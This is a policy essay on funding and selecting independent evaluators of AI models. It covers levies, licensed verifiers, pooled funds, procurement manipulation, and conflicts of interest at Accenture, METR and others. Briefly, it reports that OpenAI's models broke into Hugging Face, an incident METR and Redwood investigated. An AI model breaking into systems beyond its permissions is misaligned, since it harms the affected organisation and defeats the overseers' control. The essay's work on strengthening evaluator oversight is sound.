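| Government-approved IVOs | Licensing keeps out incompetent or dependent evaluators | Developers hire the most lenient licence holder |

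Speed is the best argument for having developers pay the evaluator. Anthropic gave urgency as its reason for paying Accenture directly. A developer that needs an auditor by the end of December can't wait for a legislature to create a levy. It can still give up some control by signing a contract for several years, paying in advance and letting someone else choose the evaluator.

Donors have allowed METR to work without payment from developers, and CNBC reports that METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own funding to pilot parts of Anthropic's embedded evaluation. But a donor can lose interest after a year or two, and some donors have ties to developers. A developer that pays an evaluator nothing can also still refuse it access to the next model, which may worry a small evaluator as much as losing a grant.

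A levy is the hardest model for developers to escape, but it is also the hardest to set up because it needs a law. Gujarat's current scheme is close to a levy, since plants must pay a fixed amount and can't choose the auditor. It also shows the weakness of relying on the state, which can neglect the agency in charge. In the United States, the Trump administration distrusted many evaluators until this autumn, and an agency under a hostile administration could give them little work while still collecting the levy. A legislature could also spend the proceeds on other things unless the law restricted them to evaluation.

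### Government-approved verifiers

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private evaluators that a government approves to check AI systems. The policy nonprofit Fathom introduced its version in June 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

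Fathom wants the government to set a public standard and license competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers meet it. IVOs would be free to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. This has an advantage over writing tests into law, because legislators would struggle to update the tests as fast as the models change. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports federal IVOs for much the same reason.

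California enacted a mild form of the idea on 9 September 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. SB 813 lets evaluators apply to the state for IVO status, and IVOs must report each year on funding sources that bear on their independence. A companion law, AB 1405, will require everyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. Registered auditors may not take work where a financial or other interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity", according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

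Neither California law requires developers to buy an audit. By contrast, a law Illinois signed in July mandates annual independent audits for major developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under both California laws, as Mondaq describes them, a developer that wants an audit can still choose and pay the auditor. A strict regulator could decide that a large fee from one client impairs objectivity, but that question is open until officials publish the criteria for IVO status, which are due by May 2027.

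The legislature did remove one incentive for lenient work. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applied to injury lawsuits over models that an approved body had certified. Courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, which would have given developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

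The federal proposal is more demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July, and Fathom helped draft it. The bill would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

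The bill has several protections against a tame IVO:

- The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings first.
- The government can order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, which would allow back-checks.
- An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a reason to report problems.
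- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report each year on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry.

A separate provision requires annual compliance audits for a larger group of developers. They may not make an auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would still choose both its auditor and its IVO, and could replace them. The government's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, so the bill creates no levy for evaluations.

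The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, small evaluators might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a risk that might have offset the temptation to please a client.

Gujarat's old system was similar. The state certified the auditors, could revoke their certificates and received their reports, while the plants chose and paid them. About 29% of readings were still false passes. A federal agency supervising a few developers could watch more closely than a board responsible for some 20,000 plants. The power to order repeat assessments is also an important difference if officials use it regularly. But Gujarat's record gives little reason to think a licence can keep auditors honest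 when nobody checks their work.

Scholl makes a similar objection, citing the rating agencies, which were also government-certified. An agency that refused to approve risky debt would have lost market share at once, while any penalty for approving it was years away. Scholl argues that IVOs would likewise meet the government's minimum standard and compete on speed and cost. Scholl adds that customers may not object to light checks. People who buy a building want it to pass a strict fire inspection, but some buyers of AI might see a light check as a sign that the developer concentrated on useful features, and much of the harm from a bad model could fall on people who never bought it.

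Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods, since they would no longer need to attract clients. This is a serious problem for Fathom's design, but Gujarat's second year suggests a solution. Auditors there received plants at random and still earned more for accurate work. An AI scheme could similarly give more assignments to IVOs whose past findings had proved accurate.

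Paying evaluators a bonus for accuracy would require a reliable way to measure it. Where no one can tell which of two evaluators was right, the bonus could reward the one that agreed with the official checker. For those evaluations, a fixed fee and random assignment would probably be safer, even if they led to somewhat less innovation.

### The AI Assessment Fund

A pooled fund could start without new legislation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund to which leading developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. The paper compares it to TÜV, Germany's technical inspection system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

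In July 2025 they put the capital spending of top companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. At 0.05%, or $1 in every $2,000, a company would pay $9.5 million to $50 million, which they round to $10 million to $50 million. They note that the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, is in the same range. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid between $9.5 million and $50 million, the fund would receive between $57 million and $300 million. The lower total is about seven times what METR spent in 2024.

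The range is well over a year old, but it is easy to update because the contribution rises by $50 million for every extra $100 billion of spending. The two higher rows below are illustrations, not estimates of any company's budget.

| One company's AI capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million |
| $200 billion | $100 million |
| $400 billion | $200 million |

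Tying a company's contribution to its spending on data centres is convenient because the contribution grows automatically, but that spending is a poor guide to how much evaluation the company's models need. A fund whose budget doubled in a year would find few additional evaluators to hire and might bid up the price of the existing ones. It could instead save the surplus or spend it on training new evaluators.

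Basing the charge on capital spending also treats companies unequally. A developer that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents computing power may have very little, even if its models are just as dangerous, because rent is an operating cost. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending is a better measure for this purpose because it includes money spent on training, security and evaluation regardless of how the company books it. At the same 0.05% rate, a developer at the bill's $10 billion threshold would pay $5 million over three years, or about $1.7 million a year.

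Either measure would need an outside check, because a developer that owes a percentage of its AI spending has a reason to minimize the spending it labels as AI.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. They would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That could get the fund started quickly, but it would also let the companies the fund is supposed to check shape its rules before anyone else joined.

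If five developers each hold one seat on a nine-seat board, no single developer controls the fund, but together they have a majority. Although they compete for customers, they may all prefer a short test to a long one, or a narrow definition of a dangerous capability. Developers should therefore hold only a minority of seats, and no other member's seat should depend on their approval. They could advise on security and access without voting on which evaluators to hire, what to test or whether to publish.

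Voluntary contributions are another weakness, because a company that provides a third of the budget could withdraw after a harsh report, and the fund's managers will know this. The fund could require each developer to commit for five years and pay a year in advance, so that a company that left over a report would still have paid for the next round of tests. The evaluators would need a similar guarantee from the fund, because losing it as a client could otherwise put any of them out of business.

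## Choosing the evaluator

When a pooled fund pays the fee, somebody still has to pick the evaluator, and that person can reward a friendly one without handling the money.

Control over access also gives developers some influence over evaluators they don't pay. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face, and they stand by their findings. But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

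### How to bend a selection

Public agencies usually buy expert services in a fixed order. For example, an agency that wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur attack a power grid would establish the need for an evaluation, write a specification, invite candidates, score their proposals, award the contract and record its reasons. A buyer who wants to steer the contract can interfere at any of these steps.

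Urgency is probably the easiest excuse for skipping the competition. An agency that has just learned that a model comes out in ten days can reasonably go straight to the one evaluator it knows. But if it learned the date in spring and did nothing, it created the urgency itself, and an official who favoured that evaluator could skip the competition simply by delaying. US law doesn't let federal agencies avoid competition because they failed to plan ahead, but no such law binds the developers that have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December.

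The specification can exclude rivals before anyone reads their proposals. A requirement for 100 full-time staff would rule out METR, which has fewer than 50. A requirement for two years' experience as an embedded evaluator would rule out almost every firm, since developers only began to appoint them this autumn, unless the agency quietly let one firm count similar experience. Narrow requirements can also be justified. For example, testing for attacks on a power grid may need people with security clearances, even if only one firm has them. A reviewer can ask the specification's author which part of the test would fail without each requirement.

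An official can steer a contract to a favoured firm through the way bids are invited. Public buyers often have to hold an open competition only above a certain value. If the threshold is $500,000 and the test will cost $1.4 million, an official can split the work into a scoping study for $480,000, a testing phase for $480,000 and a reporting phase for $440,000, and give all three to the same firm. Buying in stages can be reasonable, because a small pilot shows whether an evaluator is any good, but it looks more like splitting if the firm gets the second stage before anyone has read the results of the first. An official can also keep the contract whole and invite two rivals who are sure to lose, or give all bidders a week to write a proposal that the favoured firm has been drafting for a month.

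Manipulating the scoring leaves less evidence. Suppose the agency marks two evaluators out of 100 on expertise, independence from the developer, and readiness to start, and has announced that these will count for 50%, 40% and 10%. After the proposals arrive, an official argues that the deadline has become more pressing and changes the weights so that readiness counts for 40% and independence for 10%.

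| | Expertise | Independence | Readiness | Total with announced weights | Total with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 70 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| Evaluator B | 80 | 40 | 95 | 65.5 | 82 |

The less independent evaluator now wins easily, although nobody has changed any marks. An official who has seen the proposals can work out in a few minutes which weights produce which winner. The agency can prevent this at almost no cost by publishing the weights before it opens any proposal and refusing to change them without restarting the selection.

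A sole-source award goes to one supplier without inviting or scoring competing bids. It may be the right choice if only one evaluator can do the work. Even a properly competed award can go wrong if the winner offers a cheap, narrow test and the buyer then expands the contract without seeking other bids.

The last step is writing down the reasons for the choice, which officials often treat as a formality. A reviewer can't judge the decision from a phrase like "best overall value." A useful record contains each scorer's marks, the dates on which the buyer fixed the weights and opened the proposals, any ties to the winner, and why the runner-up lost.

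Developers spending their own money can legally ignore all of this, and the public can see very little of it in the biggest evaluation agreement announced so far.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised in his essay to bring in such evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the lead role to Faculty, a British AI company. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Faculty's staff are to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, try to make the models misbehave (red-teaming), and assess whether the models act as their developers intend.

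Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but the two announcements describe the money's purpose differently. In Anthropic's post, it is for "building capacity in this area", which apparently means independent evaluation. In the joint press release, reproduced in Investing News Network's *Accenture and Anthropic Partner to Build Team of Embedded Evaluators at Anthropic*, it is for "AI safety", which could include the salaries of Anthropic's own safety researchers. The press release ends with a standard legal warning that such statements of expectation aren't promises that anyone will meet the targets. Accenture's $1 billion is also its own spending, so the figure can't be read as the price of the contract.

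Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, but the press release omits the fee, the contract length, how Anthropic picked Accenture, and whether it considered anyone else. Private companies rarely publish such details, and Anthropic may have made a careful comparison that outsiders can't see. But it had not fully specified the work when it announced its choice. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes it as saying that many details were "still being worked out".

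Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an "Accenture Anthropic Business Group" and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, says Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping its clients adopt the models that Faculty will examine. A report that Claude was dangerous might cost Accenture much more in lost consulting work than the evaluation fee.

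Accenture's size reduces its conflict of interest. It had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so losing even $200 million a year from Anthropic would cut that by only about 0.3%. It could also steer clients to a competitor's models, since it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). And because thousands of its own people use Claude, Accenture has a reason to want to know if something is wrong with it. Some conflict remains, though, because the managers of the Claude business will still have targets to meet.

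According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic cited Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a research nonprofit may lack. It also said the "importance and urgency" of the work justified paying Accenture directly. The agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can hire other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, which it had already proposed in a policy framework in June, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes. The urgency is plausible after a summer of accidents, although Anthropic set the timetable itself.

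These facts establish a conflict of interest, but not misuse. Nothing in the announcements or coverage suggests that Anthropic overpaid, Accenture softened a finding, or either company broke a law.

### Two tests of independence

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The signatories set out five conditions:

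- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control.
- Each developer should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, with redactions only for limited reasons such as security and privacy.
- Developers should not be able to retaliate against evaluators, who need funding that will survive an unflattering report.
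- Evaluators should have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees.

Under the first condition, an independent evaluator must not belong to a developer, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or take payment that depends on the findings. The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff look like significant commercial business. If so, the agreement failed one of the letter's minimum conditions on the day both became public. Direct payment alone wouldn't violate the conditions, since the signatories didn't ask evaluators to refuse all money from developers.

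Some of the signatories stood to gain from the rule they proposed. The heads of Transluce and Vals AI and staff of METR and SecureBio all signed in a personal capacity. A ban on other commercial business would exclude many large consulting firms and leave more of the work to organisations like theirs. The rule may still be a good one, and other signatories, such as Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, don't run evaluators that compete with Accenture.

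Anthropic published its own requirements four weeks later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators to have expertise, to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. They also need enough access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic still listed Accenture as an evaluator.

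The two tests can give opposite results. Accenture probably passes Anthropic's test of financial dependence because it is so large, but seems to fail the forum's test of other business. A ten-person nonprofit that earned 80% of its income from testing Claude, and did no other work for Anthropic, would fail the first test and pass the second. A cautious buyer should apply both, because an evaluator may hold back a harsh finding either to keep a fee it can't afford to lose or to protect a more profitable relationship.

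Freedom to publish has also varied between evaluators, and the one that Anthropic pays seems to have had less of it than METR, which it doesn't pay. By mid-October METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company described its other evaluator partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. It can require METR to redact narrow categories of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

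### Choosing the people as well as the organisation

OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. thezvi calls them good picks. However, the agreements let OpenAI make further choices after the award. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can approve or reject individual members of an assessor's team. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

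These powers could undo the benefit of choosing a good evaluator. A developer could hire a strict evaluator, benefit from its reputation, and turn down its most stubborn investigator. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Apollo also negotiated some protection. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if an employee tells Apollo something that OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

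Goodfire could also end up judging models it has helped to fix. It will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs, track down unwanted behaviour and improve the models' alignment. That work is useful, and a buyer could avoid the conflict of interest by hiring one organisation to help fix the models and another to assess the result.

Developers have a legitimate reason to vet evaluators, since someone who has seen one company's training methods could take them to a competitor. The Indian Express reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The effect on competition depends on how the companies word the rule. If it applied to individuals, an evaluation organisation could comply by keeping separate teams. If it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't work for both Anthropic and OpenAI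 as it does now, and every award would leave other developers with one fewer evaluator to choose from, when there are already few.

Government evaluators face the same problem of access. According to an ITPro headline, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, the first time it had left the institute out. Companies can apparently still decide whether a public institute tests their models, even though they don't choose who runs it.

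### Questions about a public award

Public buyers are easier to challenge. In late 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the US government's testing body, planned to fund outside research on AI safety. That December, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House of Representatives' science committee wrote to NIST's director, complaining that it was unclear how the agency would choose recipients and expressing doubts about the quality of research in the field. Press reports named RAND, which later shared the Audacious Project grant with METR, as an expected recipient. NIST responded that it was exploring a competitive process and hadn't made any decisions.

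The lawmakers asked about procedure and didn't accuse anyone of misusing money. They could raise the matter before an award because NIST answers to Congress and had to brief congressional staff. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could have asked the same questions about their evaluators in time to affect the choice.

### What happens when buyers get more freedom

Economists have studied public buyers who suddenly gained or lost the freedom to choose whom to invite to bid. The studies' findings conflict, and the reasons why are useful to anyone designing a fund for AI evaluations.

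Hungary stopped requiring open auctions for contracts below a certain expected value. Szucs, in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), found that unusually many contracts then had expected values just below the threshold. Officials estimate the value themselves before they invite bids, so they can lower the estimate to avoid an auction. If 40 contracts would normally fall in a narrow band under the threshold and 90 turn up there, officials have probably lowered the estimates for about 50 of them.

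That manipulation also makes the effects of discretion harder to measure. Contracts just below the limit differ from those just above it partly because officials chose which side to put them on, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of that choice with the effects of discretion. Szucs used the timing of the reform to correct for this, and concluded that discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors. But some officials avoided auctions just because they are slow and costly to run, so a contract below the limit isn't proof of favouritism.

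The Czech Republic introduced thresholds below which officials could preselect the firms allowed to bid. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold found that contracts bunched below these thresholds. They linked the manipulation to a roughly threefold increase in the chance that a company with anonymous owners won. This is suspicious because nobody can check whether an official has a stake in such a company. It isn't direct evidence of bribery, since an owner may want privacy for other reasons.

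Italian buyers seem to have used their freedom better. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares public works on either side of a threshold below which buyers could more easily restrict who was invited. The same firms won more often below it, but the measured results were no worse and may have been better. A buyer who can invite a builder back can reward good work that no contract could fully describe, which gives builders who hope to return a reason to do it.

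*Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (2020), by Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, looked for corruption directly, using confidential records of Italian firms and officials whom the authorities had investigated for it. A large increase in discretionary procedures during the 2010s hardly raised the share of contracts won by investigated firms. Discretion was linked to corruption only where buyers invited fewer bidders than the rules required, or scored bids on matters of judgement instead of choosing the lowest price.

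Contracts for AI evaluations usually attract few bidders and need judgements of quality, so they nearly meet both conditions. The Italian finding suggests that a spending auditor with limited time should check these contracts first, though it doesn't mean that they are corrupt.

The studies apply best to government testing institutes, which buy under similar rules, and less well to developers. An official buying a bridge normally wants a sound one, so discretion may help an honest official choose a better builder. But a developer buying an evaluation of itself may prefer a weaker one, so more discretion could make the result worse even without bribery. The studies also measured outcomes such as prices and firms' productivity. None tested whether a contractor told the truth, which matters most in an audit.

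A large pooled fund could use the Hungarian and Czech method and plot its own contract values around each approval threshold. It would need hundreds of contracts to see a meaningful pattern, so a fund that signs 15 a year would do better to read every contract.

### When only a few evaluators qualify

Where competitive bidding is impractical, a fund can still limit favouritism by deciding who is qualified separately from who gets a particular job.

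The fund could choose evaluators from a prequalified panel. It would invite applications, check each evaluator's skills, security and business ties, and list everyone who passes. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers a possible starting point, with nine criteria and a two-step process for identifying organisations that are capable and suitable to build tests. It also recommends accreditation and a broker to help evaluators and AI companies work together. Vetting could take months, but once the panel exists, the fund could issue a contract in days, making it harder for a manager to claim there was no time for a fair choice.

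A list of evaluators goes out of date and can leave out new expertise. A group with a new method for detecting deception might appear the month after applications close, so the fund should accept applications all year and recheck members regularly. A panel can also become closed to outsiders. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight, The Straits Times reports. Relying heavily on one supplier can also spread its mistakes. In a headline, ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at a single testing firm, Irregular.

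The fund then has to choose an evaluator from the panel. Suppose the panel has six members. For a particular developer, two have commercial ties and one has no free staff, which leaves three. If the fund draws one at random, as the Gujarat regulator does with its pollution auditors, the developer's favourite among them has a one in three chance of getting the work. A draw takes minutes, but it ignores differences in ability. If one of the three is much better at testing for biological weapons, the fund will get a weaker evaluator two times in three. Separate lists for biology, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour would reduce this problem, though some lists might contain only one name, which would make the choice a sole-source award.

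A gentler option is rotation. An evaluator might serve for two years and then hand over to another, which limits how comfortable it can get with a developer. But each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a fuller set of the models' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A new team every year would lose a lot of time this way. The fund could appoint two evaluators and replace one each year, so that one of them always knows where the records are. It should avoid publishing the order in advance, because a developer that knows who is coming next has a year to offer them other work.

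When only one evaluator is suitable, the fund can at least publish its reasons, as US federal agencies generally have to do for sole-source awards. For an AI evaluation, the notice should describe the work, state the price, and list the other evaluators considered and why each was unsuitable. It should also disclose the winner's ties to the developer and give the date of the next competition. Writing the notice might take a day or two, and some details may have to be withheld for security. It won't stop a determined manager from choosing a friend, but it will contain specific claims that others can check. For example, if the manager writes that no other evaluator was available in October, the other evaluators can say whether anyone asked them.

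Outside scorers go further by taking the decision away from people who will have to work with the winner. In a 2024 open letter, described in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), researchers asked for a similar arrangement, with independent reviewers handling researchers' applications to evaluate AI systems. They asked for this partly out of concern that companies were selecting their own evaluators. The letter was about access, but the idea would work for paid contracts too.

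Good scorers would be hard to find. Many of the people who can judge a proposal to test for deception work for a developer or for one of the bidders. A panel of professors and retired officials would have fewer ties, but it might be impressed by a polished proposal whose flaws a specialist would notice. Removing the bidders' names wouldn't help much in such a small field, since a specialist could probably recognise METR's methods from a page or two. Scorers also need time to read the proposals, which could add a couple of weeks, and they may need security checks of their own. The developer's security staff could still decide whether a bidder can safely handle secrets, as long as they give a yes or no with reasons and don't rank the bidders.

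A developer that has to name an auditor by 31 December can't build a panel first. It could sign a contract for six months instead of several years, publish its reasons and any ties to the auditor when it announces the choice, and ask outside scorers to start choosing the next auditor in January. The first auditor could compete for the longer contract, but its months inside the company would give it an advantage, so the scorers should read its first report before they decide.

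## Handling people with a stake in the outcome

Even a careful selection can put someone with a conflict of interest in charge of the tests, because many people qualified to judge an AI model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or would like a job at one. Having such a conflict isn't misconduct, but somebody has to decide which ties a fund should simply record and which should keep a person away from the work.

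### Where the stakes come from

Shares are the easiest tie to measure. Suppose an evaluator's lead biologist used to work for a developer and still owns $1.2 million of its stock. If a harsh report would take 5% off the company's value, signing it would cost her $60,000. She may not be able to sell the stock first, because shareholders in private companies often can't. Shares in a rival developer would give her the opposite incentive, since she might gain from a damning report.

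The shares or salary of a reviewer's partner matter almost as much as the reviewer's own, because the household pools its money. Siblings, housemates and close friends can also bias a reviewer even though their finances are separate, because few people would enjoy writing that a friend's team had been careless.

Past jobs can bias people in either direction. A former employee may defend a system she helped to build, or she may have left angry. The hope of a future job is probably a stronger source of bias, because the developer can still decide whether to offer it. Even if nobody has promised her a job, an evaluator may soften her criticism of a company that pays twice her salary.

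Directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests, so it is hard to sit on a developer's board and also judge the developer, even without owning shares. Board seats can also link evaluators to each other. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that a METR board member, formerly METR's chief operating officer, had earlier been a founding adviser at Transluce. That tie would matter if a fund hired one of the two evaluators to recheck the other's work, even though it doesn't involve a developer.

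Donors can have an indirect stake in the outcome. A donor who invests in a developer may want its evaluator to be lenient, or may never fund a harsh one. Donors have real power over small organisations. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which found no record of why. The nonprofit survived on its savings.

Finally, grant-makers may fund their friends. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has its grant investigators list their conflicts at least once a year. Its legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. The process is sensible because the person with the conflict doesn't choose the remedy, but it depends on investigators disclosing their friendships.

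### METR's money and its conflict policy

METR is the best case to examine in detail because it has gone further than most evaluators to avoid taking AI developers' money and has still attracted the most criticism.

METR refuses payment from AI companies and has become stricter about gifts from their employees. In an earlier fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual staff at developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR now accepts nothing given by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it evaluates for a fair market fee. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and won't take separate grants or investments from those organisations. Both still depend on funders they could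 lose, Apollo on its clients and METR on its donors.

METR's free use of developers' models is a weak point because a developer could withdraw it without breaking a contract. Barnes listed it as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several developers gave free access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating them. METR could reduce the problem by publishing what the free use would have cost and keeping enough money in reserve to buy a year of it. It can probably afford this, since it has $71 million in new commitments.

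METR's listed donors include foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The list doesn't give amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a particular donor provides 2% of the budget or 40%. For pooled funds, the public also can't see who paid into them.

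Some of these donors have links to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big funding round, announced in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also took part. METR gets no money from Anthropic, but it gets some from organisations backed or founded by people who have had a financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This indirect conflict of interest doesn't show that either man ever tried to influence a report.

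METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. To decide what counts, it asks staff to write out the full details of any potential conflict and how the person who has it contributed. They then ask whether publishing all of this would give "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" materially less trust in the assessment.

This test has a big advantage over a list of forbidden interests because it can catch things no list would mention, such as an old friendship or a shared house. Its weakness is that people at METR have to imagine the reasonable outsider, and they may well imagine someone who knows and likes METR. They could instead send the written details, without names, to three actual outsiders, one of whom could be a known critic.

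### The case against METR, and the replies

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. In September 2026, the blogger Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to finance METR through the organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic have been suspiciously positive. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises these claims without vouching for them.

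Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, and estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 0.8% would be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation, with "no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that they hadn't literally gone to Coefficient. METR doesn't name the foundation or Coefficient among its donors, although its list ends with "many others", so the final connection Bass draws, between these organisations and METR, is unproven.

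Moskovitz's reply deals with only part of the problem. Giving shares to a foundation ends the donor's personal gain, but the foundation's budget still depends on the share price. If a foundation held $7 billion of a developer's stock and a damaging report cut the price by 5%, the foundation would have $350 million less to give away. Its staff might care about that loss even if the founder didn't.

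Bak-Coleman's criticism is broader and doesn't depend on a secret payment. He mapped the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations and repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators relied on grants from oil investors. He expects supporters to reply that some donors have given their shares to charity and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the structure of these connections, which individual good behaviour doesn't change.

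METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR for disclosing this but thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

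The best evidence against the claim that METR flatters Anthropic is METR's own published reviews. In May 2026 it concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, it criticised the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. In November it assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models and said that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

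Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding might alarm regulators, but some investors would like it. METR's staff and donors also tend to believe that AI could be catastrophic, which gives them a reason to overstate the danger. These ties could bias METR's findings in different directions, and nobody can work out the net effect from a chart of donors. Checking for bias would require someone without those ties to repeat part of METR's work.

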